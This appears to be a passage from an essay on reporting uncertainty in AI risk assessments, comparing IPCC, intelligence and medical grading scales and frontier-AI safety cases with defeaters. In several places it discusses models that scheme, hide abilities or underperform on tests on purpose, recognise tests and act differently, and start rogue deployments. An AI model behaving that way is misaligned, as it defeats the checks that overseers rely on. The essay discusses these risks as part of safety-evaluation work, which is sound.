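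The two scales are not fully independent. In most cases a team gives either a probability or a level of confidence, and Mastrandrea and colleagues expect confidence to be high or very high before a team assigns a likelihood. Under this rule, an AI developer with only a few noisy tests would normally have to describe the state of its evidence instead of calling a catastrophe "very unlikely".

Some other instructions suit conflicting evidence well. Authors should not write "about as likely as not" when they simply don't know. If an effect could be positive or negative, they should describe the evidence or conditions for each direction. Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest that team members write down their own estimates before any discussion, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it.

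According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010), the 2010 version was a revision meant to distinguish the measures more clearly and get all three of the panel's working groups to apply them consistently. The revision only partly succeeded. *Confident, likely, or both*, an analysis of three later IPCC special reports, notes that critics had found the framework inconsistently applied and the differences between its scales unclear, and that the IPCC had still not updated it. The analysis also found that IPCC authors' use of confidence terms was still increasing.

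### Two statements for every intelligence judgement

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees US intelligence agencies, sets standards for their analysis in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive requires analysts to explain the uncertainty in each major judgement, covering both how likely the event is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgement. For likelihood, analysts choose from seven bands, each with two equivalent names, such as "likely" and "probable". Their confidence may depend on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and their understanding of the topic.

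Analysts must not state a level of confidence and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. For example, they would write that an invasion is likely, then say in a new sentence that they have moderate confidence in this judgement and explain why. They should also separate information from assumptions, assess plausible alternatives, and name indicators that would change their minds. Later technical amendments dealt with training and the office that handles analysts' complaints, but kept the likelihood bands and the rule on separate sentences.

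The bands differ from the IPCC's:

| IPCC term | IPCC band | US intelligence term | US intelligence band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
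| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

An event with a 60% chance is "likely" in an American intelligence report and "about as likely as not" in a climate report. When an AI developer writes "likely" without saying which scale, if any, it is using, readers have to guess what probability it means.

The confidence half of the system has worked less well. ODNI did not define high, moderate or low confidence. As a result, most agencies used the same three levels but disagreed about the criteria, according to a 2019 staff paper that the National Intelligence University (2024) wrote for the agencies and ODNI later released. All of them put the most weight on the quality of sources, while some also counted the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. Analysts seemed to default to "moderate". Some of the confusion went back to before the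 directive, since the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons had also stated levels of confidence without explaining them. The university was unsure that the agencies should keep confidence levels at all, and asked readers whether to reinforce, refine or replace them, or do nothing.

### How medicine marks evidence down

Medicine has a more explicit procedure for grading confidence. Panels that write treatment guidelines often use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which rates the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. The panel reports the size of the effect separately, with its statistical interval. High certainty means the true effect is probably close to the estimate, and low certainty means it may be substantially different.

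Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies traditionally starts at low. A panel can then mark the evidence down for any of five reasons:

- **Risk of bias:** flaws in how researchers ran the studies.
- **Inconsistency:** unexplained differences between the studies' results.
- **Indirectness:** patients, treatments or outcomes that differ from those in the panel's question.
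- **Imprecision:** too few people or events, so that the interval is wide.
- **Publication bias:** signs that researchers have left unfavourable results unpublished.

Each problem lowers the rating by one level, or two if it is very serious. The rating for observational evidence can also rise, for example if the effect is very large. Under later guidance, non-randomised studies can start at high if the panel compares each of them closely with an ideal trial. The panel decides separately how strongly to recommend the treatment, since good evidence of a tiny benefit may not justify a strong recommendation.

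The wet-lab trial by Hong and colleagues shows how this would work for AI. Because the trial was randomised, an assessor would start by rating its evidence high. For a question about novices using the models of mid-2025, the assessor would mark it down at least once for imprecision, to moderate or below. For a question about a model released in 2026, the assessor would mark it down again for indirectness, to low or very low. Another assessor who disagreed with the rating could see exactly which deductions they disputed. The intelligence directive gives no comparable way to find out why one agency wrote "moderate" and another wrote "low".

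### How readers interpret the words

A likelihood scale helps only if readers interpret its terms roughly as intended. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested this in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, using 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. The volunteers read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, a few of which the researchers had reworded to balance the terms. For each sentence, they gave their best estimate of the probability the IPCC authors intended, and the lowest and highest values they thought consistent with the wording.

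One group had no guidance. A second could open the IPCC's translation table at any time. The third saw the full official range of numbers beside each term, and the fourth saw a narrower range within it. The table shows the median best estimates for the first two groups combined and for the last two combined.

| Term | Official meaning | Median without numbers in the text | Median with numbers in the text |
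|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentences didn't include numbers, the median reader gave "very unlikely" the same probability as "unlikely". A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Access to the translation table helped only slightly. Including numbers in the sentence itself reduced the share of best estimates outside the official bands from 53% to 41%. Even then, the median estimate for "very unlikely" was 17%, although the text beside the phrase gave a figure of 10% or less.

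The same team repeated the study in 2012 with a nationally representative American sample. Readers again interpreted the probabilities as closer to 50% than intended, and their interpretations varied with their ideology and views on climate change. The 2009 volunteers had shown no consistent pattern of that kind.

The largest experiment, published in 2014, covered 24 countries. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes its 25 samples in 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses to eight IPCC sentences. The researchers randomly assigned people to see either the usual wording, with the translation table available, or the same wording with a range printed beside each term. In every sample, readers took the statements to be closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to FERN's news summary, *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*,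 27% of people interpreted the terms as the IPCC does, and 40% did when they also saw the numbers. The printed ranges also made interpretations more alike across languages, which matters because the problem is worse in some countries than others. *Lost in translation* found that Chinese readers strayed much further from the official meanings than British readers did.

Budescu also describes another remedy, redrawing the bands to fit everyday usage. He and his colleagues worked out new cut-off points from the American responses, then checked them against Australian and British responses to the same IPCC sentences. Interpretations fell inside the new bands about 40% of the time, compared with 26% for the official ones. He recommends using new bands that do not overlap and giving a numerical range wherever a term appears.

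IPCC authors disagreed about whether to act on the 2014 results. Verma, Howgego and Padma quote one who thought the panel should consider them carefully and another, N. H. Ravindranath, who saw no need for change because no policymaker from the 195 countries at a recent launch had seriously objected to the wording. That is weak evidence that the policymakers understood it, since a minister who takes "very unlikely" to mean one chance in three has no reason to complain. Officials with expert staff may do better than the ordinary readers in the experiments, but safety assessments mostly use words from the low end of the scale, where the 2009 volunteers did worst. Printing the numbers takes little effort and is clearly worthwhile, but most people in the 2014 study misread the terms even with the numbers printed.

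### A biological finding written twice

A developer that wanted a clear verdict from the wet-lab trial might write:

> The models do not significantly increase a novice's ability to do the laboratory work needed to make a virus.

To grade the likelihood, the developer needs a more definite claim, such as that AI more than doubled a novice's chance of success at a typical task. If the uncertainty in the trial's pooled multiplier (1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62) is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is about 13%. (The same approximation gives about 85% for any positive effect, very close to the researchers' own figure.) The developer could then write:

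> The leading models of mid-2025 are unlikely (roughly 10–15%) to have more than doubled a novice's chance of success at a typical laboratory task. Confidence in this estimate is moderate at best, because the estimate comes from one randomised trial in which few people completed the main tasks. Confidence that it applies to the model now awaiting release is low, because nobody has repeated the trial with that model, and newer models give more accurate advice.

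The second version replaces "significantly" with an effect of a stated size. Budescu and colleagues recommend this precision because readers who seem to disagree about a probability may be interpreting the event differently. An official who would want safeguards at even a one-in-twenty chance of a doubling can see that the chance is higher. The verdict would have reassured that official. The printed range also removes an ambiguity, because 13% is "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale but "very unlikely" on the intelligence scale.

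Stating confidence separately also shows what work remains. A trial with the new model could raise confidence a great deal, regardless of how it changed the likelihood estimate. Until someone runs one, the developer has a reason to prefer safeguards that it can later remove.

Supporters of verdicts can reply that the second version is harder to prove wrong. If a new trial found that AI had tripled novices' success, the developer could point out that it had claimed only low confidence. They are partly right, because a single event cannot refute a 13% estimate. But reviewers can score a long run of estimates, since outcomes given a 13% chance should happen about 13% of the time. ODNI asks for clear statements partly so that reviewers can check their accuracy later. AI developers could build a record of scored estimates on narrower questions, such as whether outside testers will break a safeguard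 within a month, but nobody can build one on catastrophes.

### How AI assessments express uncertainty

Many published AI evaluations omit basic statistics. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (August 2026), Wilson, Kang and colleagues reviewed 22 studies of bias in hiring tools. Of the 28 results, 21 were single figures with no interval or other measure of variability, and only four had variability estimates throughout. Twenty of the 21 metrics in these studies measured how severe the unfairness was, and only one could express how probable it was. In their initial review, they found no study that formally described uncertainty from a lack of knowledge, as opposed to chance variation in the data. These were academic studies of hiring, so the proportions may be quite different in developers' reports on dangerous capabilities.

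Wilson and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier test of language models that rank job applicants, and their results show why a narrow interval does not justify high confidence. They compared selection rates for equally qualified Black and white men, using a ratio in which 1 means equal treatment. One model's average ratio was 0.763, with a narrow 95% interval of 0.759 to 0.768. The model discriminated in about 55% of cases under a common rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as discriminatory, but in about 21% under a cut-off of 0.666 based on statistical significance. More data of the same kind would narrow both estimates but could not show which definition of discrimination is right, so Wilson and colleagues classed the knowledge behind their assessment as weak.

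They propose an AI Risk Report Card, which would list the activity, the consequence, its severity, the chance variation, the gaps in knowledge and an overall level of risk. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether it helps readers. The overall rating may undo some of the benefit of listing the others separately. Their sample card rates the hiring model "very high risk" based on moderate harm and high uncertainty, and a reader who sees only that rating cannot tell whether the harm is great or the evidence is poor.

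In May 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an independent pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR had access to the participating companies' most capable internal models and some confidential information. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the main conclusion was that the agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge.

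"Plausibly" is on neither official scale, and readers could take it to mean anything from a few per cent to better than even. It also covers both ability and motive, although evidence about what agents can do may be much stronger than evidence about what they are inclined to do. METR is more exact about the limits of its evidence. It gives the assessment window as 16 February to 16 March, calls the exercise a pilot, and states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions apart from the redactions it discloses. These details help readers judge how far to trust the finding and how quickly it will go out of date. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* divides the subject into separate analyses, including whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment and whether agents could do serious harm without being caught. An assessor could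 grade likelihood and confidence for each.

Anthropic's description of the catastrophic risk from Mythos Preview as "very low but not negligible" is hard to place on a scale. The IPCC's lowest band runs from 0 to 1%, and the lowest band used by intelligence analysts starts at 1%. Neither scale separates a 0.5% chance from a 0.001% chance, although a $50 million safeguard against a $100 billion loss would be worth buying only at the higher probability. Developers would need finer bands for low probabilities, which their evidence may not support. Assessors could more easily state the probability at which the decision would change and how confident they are that the risk is below it. Anthropic came closer to grading likelihood and confidence separately for Mythos 5, when it rated the risk from new weapons as low but significantly uncertain.

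### Where the grades can mislead

According to the National Intelligence University, critics of confidence levels say that these levels give a false sense of precision and misapply a tool that belongs in statistics. The danger is real in AI safety, where "moderate confidence" may reflect only a conversation among the staff who wrote the report. But omitting the grades would not make readers more careful, because they would form their own impressions of the odds. It is better to print a range as wide as the evidence warrants and give the reasons for each grade. Budescu and colleagues found that readers who saw narrower printed ranges gave narrower ranges themselves.

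Readers may also take "low confidence" to mean "unlikely". Mastrandrea and colleagues warn authors that confidence is not a probability, and ODNI introduced the two-sentence rule after senior officials complained that they were confused, but the rule did not end the confusion. The Budescu experiments tested only words for likelihood, so they do not show how often readers make this mistake. It could do serious damage in a safety report. If an assessor reports low confidence in the finding that a model could help build a weapon, meaning only that the tests were poor, an official may conclude that the model probably couldn't. It would be safer to write that the evidence is weak and the estimate could change a lot in either direction.

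The two grades also limit each other. The National Intelligence University calls it nonsensical for an analyst to write that an invasion will almost certainly happen tomorrow and then claim low confidence in that judgement, since poor evidence gives no grounds for near-certainty. "Very low risk, low confidence" looks just as odd, but it can make sense if the low estimate comes from general experience, such as very few people ever having attempted such an attack, while the tests of the model itself are weak. The report should then name that experience as its main evidence and grade it too.

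When evidence conflicts, the most serious weakness is that the same confidence grade can describe very different situations. An assessor may have low confidence because nobody has done the relevant studies, or because several good studies disagree. The obvious response to missing studies is to do them, but when studies disagree, the assessor needs to find out why. For example, AISI and OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra under different conditions and ranked it differently against the older model.

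The intelligence system does a poor job of showing whether evidence conflicts. ODNI requires analysts to acknowledge significant contrary information, but the confidence level does not show whether there was any. GRADE does better because a panel records whether it marked the evidence down for imprecision or for inconsistency, although both deductions can lead to the same "low" rating. The IPCC's grid is the best of the three because it rates evidence and agreement separately, so "limited evidence, medium agreement" and "robust evidence, low agreement" are different cells.

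That advantage depends on authors printing both grades. If they combine them into a single level of confidence, as IPCC authors increasingly do, readers can find the distinction only in the traceable account, not in the headline. The two grades also overlap, because authors consider consistency when they grade the evidence, so a conflict between studies can lower both. And readers can't learn from "low agreement" who disagrees, or whether the dispute is about the data, the interpretation or the decision.

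## The case for a safety argument that lists its own doubts

In a safety case, the assessor breaks the conclusion into smaller claims, lists the evidence for each, and notes the known reasons for doubt next to the steps they affect. Readers can then see which step of the reasoning experts dispute, which they couldn't learn from a grade such as "low agreement". The case still ends in a verdict, but readers can trace it back to individual tests and see what would overturn it.

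The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers in aviation, railways and offshore energy later adopted them. Engineers are supposed to keep a case current from the start of development until the system is retired. AI developers have only begun to write safety cases. Anthropic's 2025 sabotage risk report was an early attempt, and the same year Google DeepMind published a case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that conflict with those of the people using it.

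### From the top claim to the tests

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model is not skilled enough at hacking to pose an unacceptable risk. This is an inability argument, because it relies on what the model cannot do even without safeguards. The developer of a more capable model would need to argue that the safeguards work (a control argument) or that the model would behave well although it could do harm (a trustworthiness argument).

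The template uses a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. Claims are statements about the world, and arguments are the steps that connect them to each other and to the evidence. The upper part of the case looks like this:

- Top claim: deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk.
  - Sub-claim: the system would not make attackers who use conventional methods more capable in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. The evidence is the model's scores on hacking tests.
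  - Sub-claim: the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. The evidence is that the developer monitors for new kinds of attack, has a procedure for revising the safety case, and can take the system offline in an emergency.

The case decomposes the top claim into two sub-claims. This works only if conventional and novel attacks together cover every possible attack, so the case includes a side-claim that they do, which is true by definition.

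Lower in the safety case, the developer has to replace things it cannot measure with things it can, because nobody can run a trial in which criminals use the model against a power station. Goemans and colleagues therefore start from a specific threat, such as a technically minded non-expert who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The model would be dangerous in this respect if it raised that person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer tests the model on "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver has to find a string of text hidden in a target system. The claim at the bottom of the case is that the model did not score above the apprentice's level, and the evidence for it is the test result and an independent review of that result.

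Each of these substitutions also needs a side-claim, for example that the challenges are a good guide to real attacks. Goemans and colleagues give no evidence for two important ones. They assume that they have considered every relevant aspect of the test tasks. They also assume that the model's score could be misleadingly low only if testers did not try hard enough or the model underperformed on purpose. Either could be wrong, and a reader who saw only the test score would not know that the verdict depended on them.

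### Three kinds of defeater

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, expanded part of the cyber template and described three kinds, all of which occur in it:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false. The expanded case includes the claim that the developer would detect every novel attack within a day, but in the past some novel attacks have gone unnoticed for many weeks.
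- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. Testers give the model extra training on hacking examples to bring out its full ability. A hostile government may have a better, private collection of software flaws to train it on, so a low score in the developer's tests is weaker evidence than it looks.
- An undercutting defeater is a reason to reject the inference even if the evidence is sound. A model may really have failed each set of challenges and still be useful in an attack, because skills can combine in ways that separate scores miss.

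A safety case that used the wet-lab trial by Hong and colleagues to argue that a 2026 model cannot help novices make a virus would face all three kinds of doubt. The computer study, in which novices gained much more from AI, counts against the claim itself. The trial's small size undermines the evidence, and the age of its models undercuts the inference to a newer one. A larger trial would fix the weak statistics, but only a trial with the new model would support a conclusion about that model.

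### Resolved, accepted or open

Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI have developed a stricter version of the safety case. In *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), they ask engineers to record in the case each defeater, or reason to doubt the argument, and what they did about it. Engineers first build the positive argument, then search for defeaters, and finally assess the doubts that remain. Bloomfield and Rushby want "indefeasible" confidence, which means that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision.

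When someone raises a defeater against a claim, the engineers gather evidence for and against it. If they can refute the defeater, the claim stands and the refutation stays on record. If they can't, they must change the system or the argument. They may accept a minor remaining doubt as a residual risk, after judging how likely and how serious the harm would be. Until they have done one of these things, the claim counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim. A developer therefore cannot outweigh an unexplained bad result with a larger number of good ones.

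Barrett and colleagues followed the doubt about slow detection through this procedure. They thought the doubt would probably prove justified, since attackers work hard to stay hidden. If the problem were serious and the developer could not fix it, the case would fail. To continue the exercise, they supposed that the developer could eventually detect novel attacks and that only the speed was in question. The developer could then accept the delay as a residual risk, but only after estimating how likely a novel attack was and how much damage it would do before it was detected. Nobody can estimate these well for a kind of attack that nobody has seen, and Assurance 2.0 does not include a method for doing so.

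Conflicting evidence can also rule out an entire line of argument. GPT-6 Astra's success against AISI's simulated company network is strong evidence against any claim that the model could not help conventional attackers. OpenAI could counter this defeater by replying that the test conditions favoured the model. That reply would justify some caution about applying the result to real networks, but it would not restore the claim of inability. A safety case for Astra would therefore have to rely on safeguards, and its defeaters would concern ways around them.

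### Why small doubts add up

Barrett and colleagues also tried to calculate how confident a reader should be in part of the cyber case. They used the claim that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. This requires the developer to detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within the next five, and shut the model down within one more. Each of these claims has a body of evidence and a side-claim that the evidence is relevant, which makes six components. The seventh is a side-claim that no time passes between the stages.

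If the conclusion needs all seven components, and they are independent, confidence in the conclusion is the product of the seven confidences. At 95% each:

0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70

A more cautious method, the sum of doubts, subtracts every component's doubt from 1:

1 − 7 × 0.05 = 0.65

This gives a lower bound. With either method, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each component to have 95% confidence in the conclusion.

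| Confidence in each component | Product of all seven | Sum-of-doubts lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 90% | 48% | 30% |
| 80% | 21% | 0% |

Barrett and colleagues gave seven components of a safety case illustrative confidence values between 60% and 90%. The product was about 17%, and the lower bound on confidence in all seven together was zero. These seven are only a small part of a full case. If a case had 50 components, each would need a value of about 99.9% for the product to reach 95%.

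Independence means that learning of one component's failure would not change the odds on the others. That is doubtful here, because the same team and budget may support detection, revision and shutdown. If the failures tend to happen together, the chance that all seven components hold is higher than 70%. It would reach its maximum of 95% if the components only ever failed together, and its minimum of 65% if no two ever failed at once. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but the sum-of-doubts bound is valid without it.

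These percentages describe the argument, and a weak argument can have a true conclusion. The doubt in a safety case also differs from the chance of catastrophe. Suppose the top claim is that no catastrophe can happen by some route, and that if the claim is false, the chance of a catastrophe is 1%. With 95% confidence in the claim, the overall chance is 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05%. This is exactly the chance at which a $50 million safeguard against a $100 billion loss becomes worth its cost. Even a case that reached 95% might therefore not justify going without the safeguard when losses are that large.

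### When separate arguments help

A developer can raise its confidence by finding a second argument for the same claim, so that the claim survives if either argument does. Take two arguments at 70% each. If they are independent, both fail only 9% of the time:

1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91

Assuming independence is optimistic here, though it was closer to pessimistic for the chain of seven. Suppose there is a 10% chance that both arguments share a fatal flaw, such as a test the model can recognise, and that each is still 70% reliable overall. Confidence in the claim then falls from 91% to about 86%. If the two arguments always fail together, confidence is 70%, the same as with one argument.

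The same reasoning applies to two tests of one claim. Barrett and colleagues take a formula from Bloomfield and Rushby for the value of a second piece of evidence, *E₂*, to someone who already has *E₁* in support of claim *C*:

P(*C* | *E₁*, *E₂*) / P(*C* | *E₁*) = P(*E₂* | *C*, *E₁*) / P(*E₂* | *E₁*)

The second result adds the most support when it is likely if the claim is true but hard to predict from the first result alone. Suppose an assessor is 70% confident after one test that a model lacks some skill, and plans a second test that a model without the skill would pass 95% of the time. If a model with the skill would pass only 45% of the time, a pass raises the assessor's confidence to 83%. If the second test closely resembles the first, and a model with the skill that passed the first would also pass the second 90% of the time, a pass raises it to only 71%. A developer that reports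 passes on ten similar tests may therefore have little more evidence than a developer that reports one pass.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) offers a newer method that treats sub-claims differently according to how independent and diverse they are. The method should suit AI cases better than simple multiplication, if someone can establish how independent the arguments are.

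The bigger problem is that the starting percentages are often experts' guesses. Barrett and colleagues instead asked 50 copies of a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, to play different experts and forecast whether the template's eight defeaters would hold up. The average forecast was between 62% and 73% for seven of them, and 19% for the possibility that a scheming model could hide its abilities during extra training. Repeated runs gave similar answers, but copies of one model share its blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence that they were right.

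Practitioners are sceptical of such numbers. Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 of them for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024). By Barrett and colleagues' count, 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one a positive view. The arithmetic can also discourage candour, because admitting another assumption always lowers the total. Bloomfield and Rushby allow manual corrections for this and recommend the numbers mainly for comparing versions of an argument. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), they argue that no single measurement can capture confidence in a case. The calculation is still useful as a warning. A developer that claims to be very sure of a long argument should be able to explain why its doubts do not add up in this way.

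### A draft with 17 unresolved doubts

For *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent 12 weeks working through a fictional company's decision about whether to use an AI model. The company, RobotCorp, makes robots that share a workspace with people, and its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write some of the robots' software. Their safety case is an unfinished draft.

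The top claim of the case is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death or more than one casualty. Beneath the claim, the team published a table of 18 defeaters. One was obsolete because the team had withdrawn the assumption it attacked. The other 17 were open or unresolved. The team rated six of them high in severity, including one that was rated high only for the part of the case about the agent's inability to scheme.

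Several of the 17 doubts would apply to real AI products. The agent might act faster than human overseers can respond. It might recognise a test and behave differently. The tests of its stealth and situational awareness used the same method, so a flaw in that method could invalidate both. Employees might also change how they work in unforeseeable ways once they have the agent, and the team did not think better evidence would resolve that doubt.

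One defeater is that nobody had derived the target of 1 in 10,000 or assessed how much confidence it deserved. The draft nevertheless divides the target, allotting half to harm that involves human malice, a quarter to mistakes by the agent and a quarter, or 1 in 40,000, to scheming. It then allots the whole 1 in 40,000 to the agent's product code, which leaves nothing for harm that a scheming agent might do through the company's other systems. The team acknowledges that it has not yet set that last division. It rated the missing derivation as moderate in severity, which seems lenient, because without a justified target RobotCorp cannot know how much evidence is enough, and an executive could easily mistake the precise-looking fractions for calculated results.

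The team began by asking whether to deploy the agent, but listing so many problems led it to ask only whether to fund more controls and gather the evidence for a later decision. It also noted that an open defeater does not prove that a case will fail. Since nobody's product or job was at stake, the exercise cannot show whether a real company would publish such a table or change its plans because of it.

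Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues had hoped to reuse Google DeepMind's case that its model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming. But that case covered use inside Google under Google's own oversight, which customers who buy the model do not get. They also expect such inability arguments to stop working for the most capable models, and cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

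### Setting out to prove that something is safe

The main objection to safety cases is that their authors start from the conclusion. The best-known example involves a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet for the Ministry of Defence.

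Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, examined that case in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for some 30 years, and had treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise. They failed to recognise that escaping fuel could reach a very hot air duct, which is probably how the aircraft was destroyed. Haddon-Cave also found that BAE Systems had left many hazards open or unclassified while giving its customer the impression that the job was complete. This suggests that listing doubts is not enough, since the Nimrod's safety case had open items too.

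Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour. She wanted engineers to assume that the system is unsafe and look for the ways it could cause harm. She also noted that there was little research on whether safety cases work.

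Leveson's criticism applies at least as strongly to AI. AI developers largely design their own tests, whereas aircraft makers can draw on decades of accident records. One defeater that Goemans and colleagues list is that testers may choose tasks the model does badly, perhaps because they are under pressure to release it. They also doubt that a developer would shut down a profitable model in an emergency, although the safety case partly depends on the developer being willing to do so.

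*Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), by John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University, proposes building the whole argument out of doubts. Confidence in a claim should grow as engineers find reasons to doubt it and eliminate them. Engineers then have to look for problems, because they have no other way to gain confidence. They write the result as two numbers, the doubts resolved and the doubts identified. RobotCorp's table would score at most 1 out of 18.

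But the count is easy to abuse. A developer could add ten trivial doubts, resolve them all and report 11 out of 28, with every serious problem still open. Diemert and colleagues point out that the method does not define how much confidence should rise when engineers resolve a doubt. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether confidence should rise above its original level or only return to it. A list of doubts is therefore more useful if the developer ranks them by how much each would weaken the top claim.

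Another response is to have people who want to find defeaters search for them. Barrett and colleagues recommend challengers inside the company who did not work on the case, followed by outside reviewers. They compare this to a trial, in which a prosecutor's bias offsets a defence lawyer's. Some evidence from practice supports this approach. Outside reviewers of a missile defence system found that it could launch by accident, and one person involved said they found the problem because they had no wish to confirm that the system was safe.

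But the comparison with a trial is weaker than it looks, because a challenger employed by an AI company has neither a prosecutor's legal powers to obtain evidence nor a judge or jury to decide who is right. An outside reviewer may see only what the company chooses to share. Independent challenge will probably find more defeaters than the argument's authors would alone, but it will correct a wrong conclusion only if someone other than the authors decides when a doubt has been resolved.

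The 2026 RobotCorp paper extends Assurance 2.0 with questions for catching a safety case that is too neat. Reviewers ask whether the authors have left out awkward facts, glossed over dissenting expert views, or made the argument work only by narrowing the system it covers. These questions address what went wrong with the Nimrod more directly than the confidence arithmetic does. The RobotCorp team asked them about its own draft and reported no such problems. But it noted elsewhere that the draft still used an inability argument it considered flawed, which suggests that outsiders should ask the questions.

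### What happens to the doubts at the top

Most people who rely on a safety case will read its top claim and little else, and that claim is usually a plain statement such as "deploying the system does not pose unacceptable risk". Goemans and colleagues concede that their claims are binary, which treats any claim with enough support as certain. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield et al., 2021) describes how engineers who judge that they have dealt with the defeaters may sum up what is left as "adequate" confidence. A reader of that summary cannot tell whether a claim survived a close dispute or was never doubted.

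If engineers apply Assurance 2.0 strictly, they cannot present the top claim as supported while any doubt, or "defeater", is open. RobotCorp's 17 doubts would have blocked the claim. But once engineers accept a doubt as a residual risk, it no longer affects the top claim, so calling a serious doubt minor is an obvious way around the rule for a developer under commercial pressure.

Barrett and colleagues suggest giving executives a one-page chart that rates the evidence, the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the calculated confidence. In their example, the calculated confidence is low, and they expect an executive to ask why. They also propose a signed statement in which the evaluator explains which doubts they explored and what evidence would prove them wrong. Both would help, but the chart's "agreement" rating has the same drawback as the one on the IPCC's grid.

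A top claim of "acceptably safe" therefore does still hide the conflict from anyone who stops there. The remedy is to write the most important accepted doubts into the claim. For the cyber case, it might read:

> Deploying the model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk if we can detect a new kind of attack within a day. We have not shown that we can, and attackers have sometimes stayed hidden for weeks. We accept this risk because we expect such attacks to be rare.

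This is only a few lines longer than the original, and an official could disagree with it without reading the rest of the case. It also makes visible a judgement by the developer, "we expect such attacks to be rare", that a reviewer might reject. If a reviewer rejects it and the developer goes ahead anyway, the safety case may contain only the developer's view that the doubt is minor, unless someone also publishes the reviewer's objection.

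## The case for publishing disagreement among assessors

Supporters of publishing disagreement argue that when competent assessors differ, the report should state who disagrees, about what, and why, alongside the conclusion that prevailed. They want readers to get a reviewer's objection from the reviewer rather than from the developer that overruled it.

One reason to publish disagreement is that an agreed text loses information. Suppose a safeguard is worth adding only if the probability of a catastrophe is above 5%, and three assessors have to give a single figure. Two of them put the probability at 1% and the third puts it at 20%. If they report the average, about 7%, an official should add the safeguard. If they report the middle estimate, 1%, the official shouldn't. The decision then depends on how the assessors combined their estimates, and the official can't see that they disagreed.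 For example, they would also have reported 7% if all three had believed it. But when one assessor is far from the others, the official's best next step is to find out what that person knows.

Supporters also think recorded dissent is harder to suppress. A manager can ask for milder wording in a draft report without any outsider learning of it. Deleting a signed objection is riskier, because its author will notice and may have a right to complain.

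### Procedures in medicine, food safety and nuclear power

The European Medicines Agency must by law include disagreement in its opinions. Regulation 726/2004 requires its scientific committees to seek a consensus. If they fail, the opinion must contain the majority's position and the divergent positions, with the grounds for each. The committee for human medicines has one member from each EU country and up to five co-opted experts, so it can recommend a medicine by 17 votes to 15. Members who disagree write down their reasons, which the agency publishes with its assessment. A doctor can then see whether the minority doubted that the medicine works or thought its side effects were too serious.

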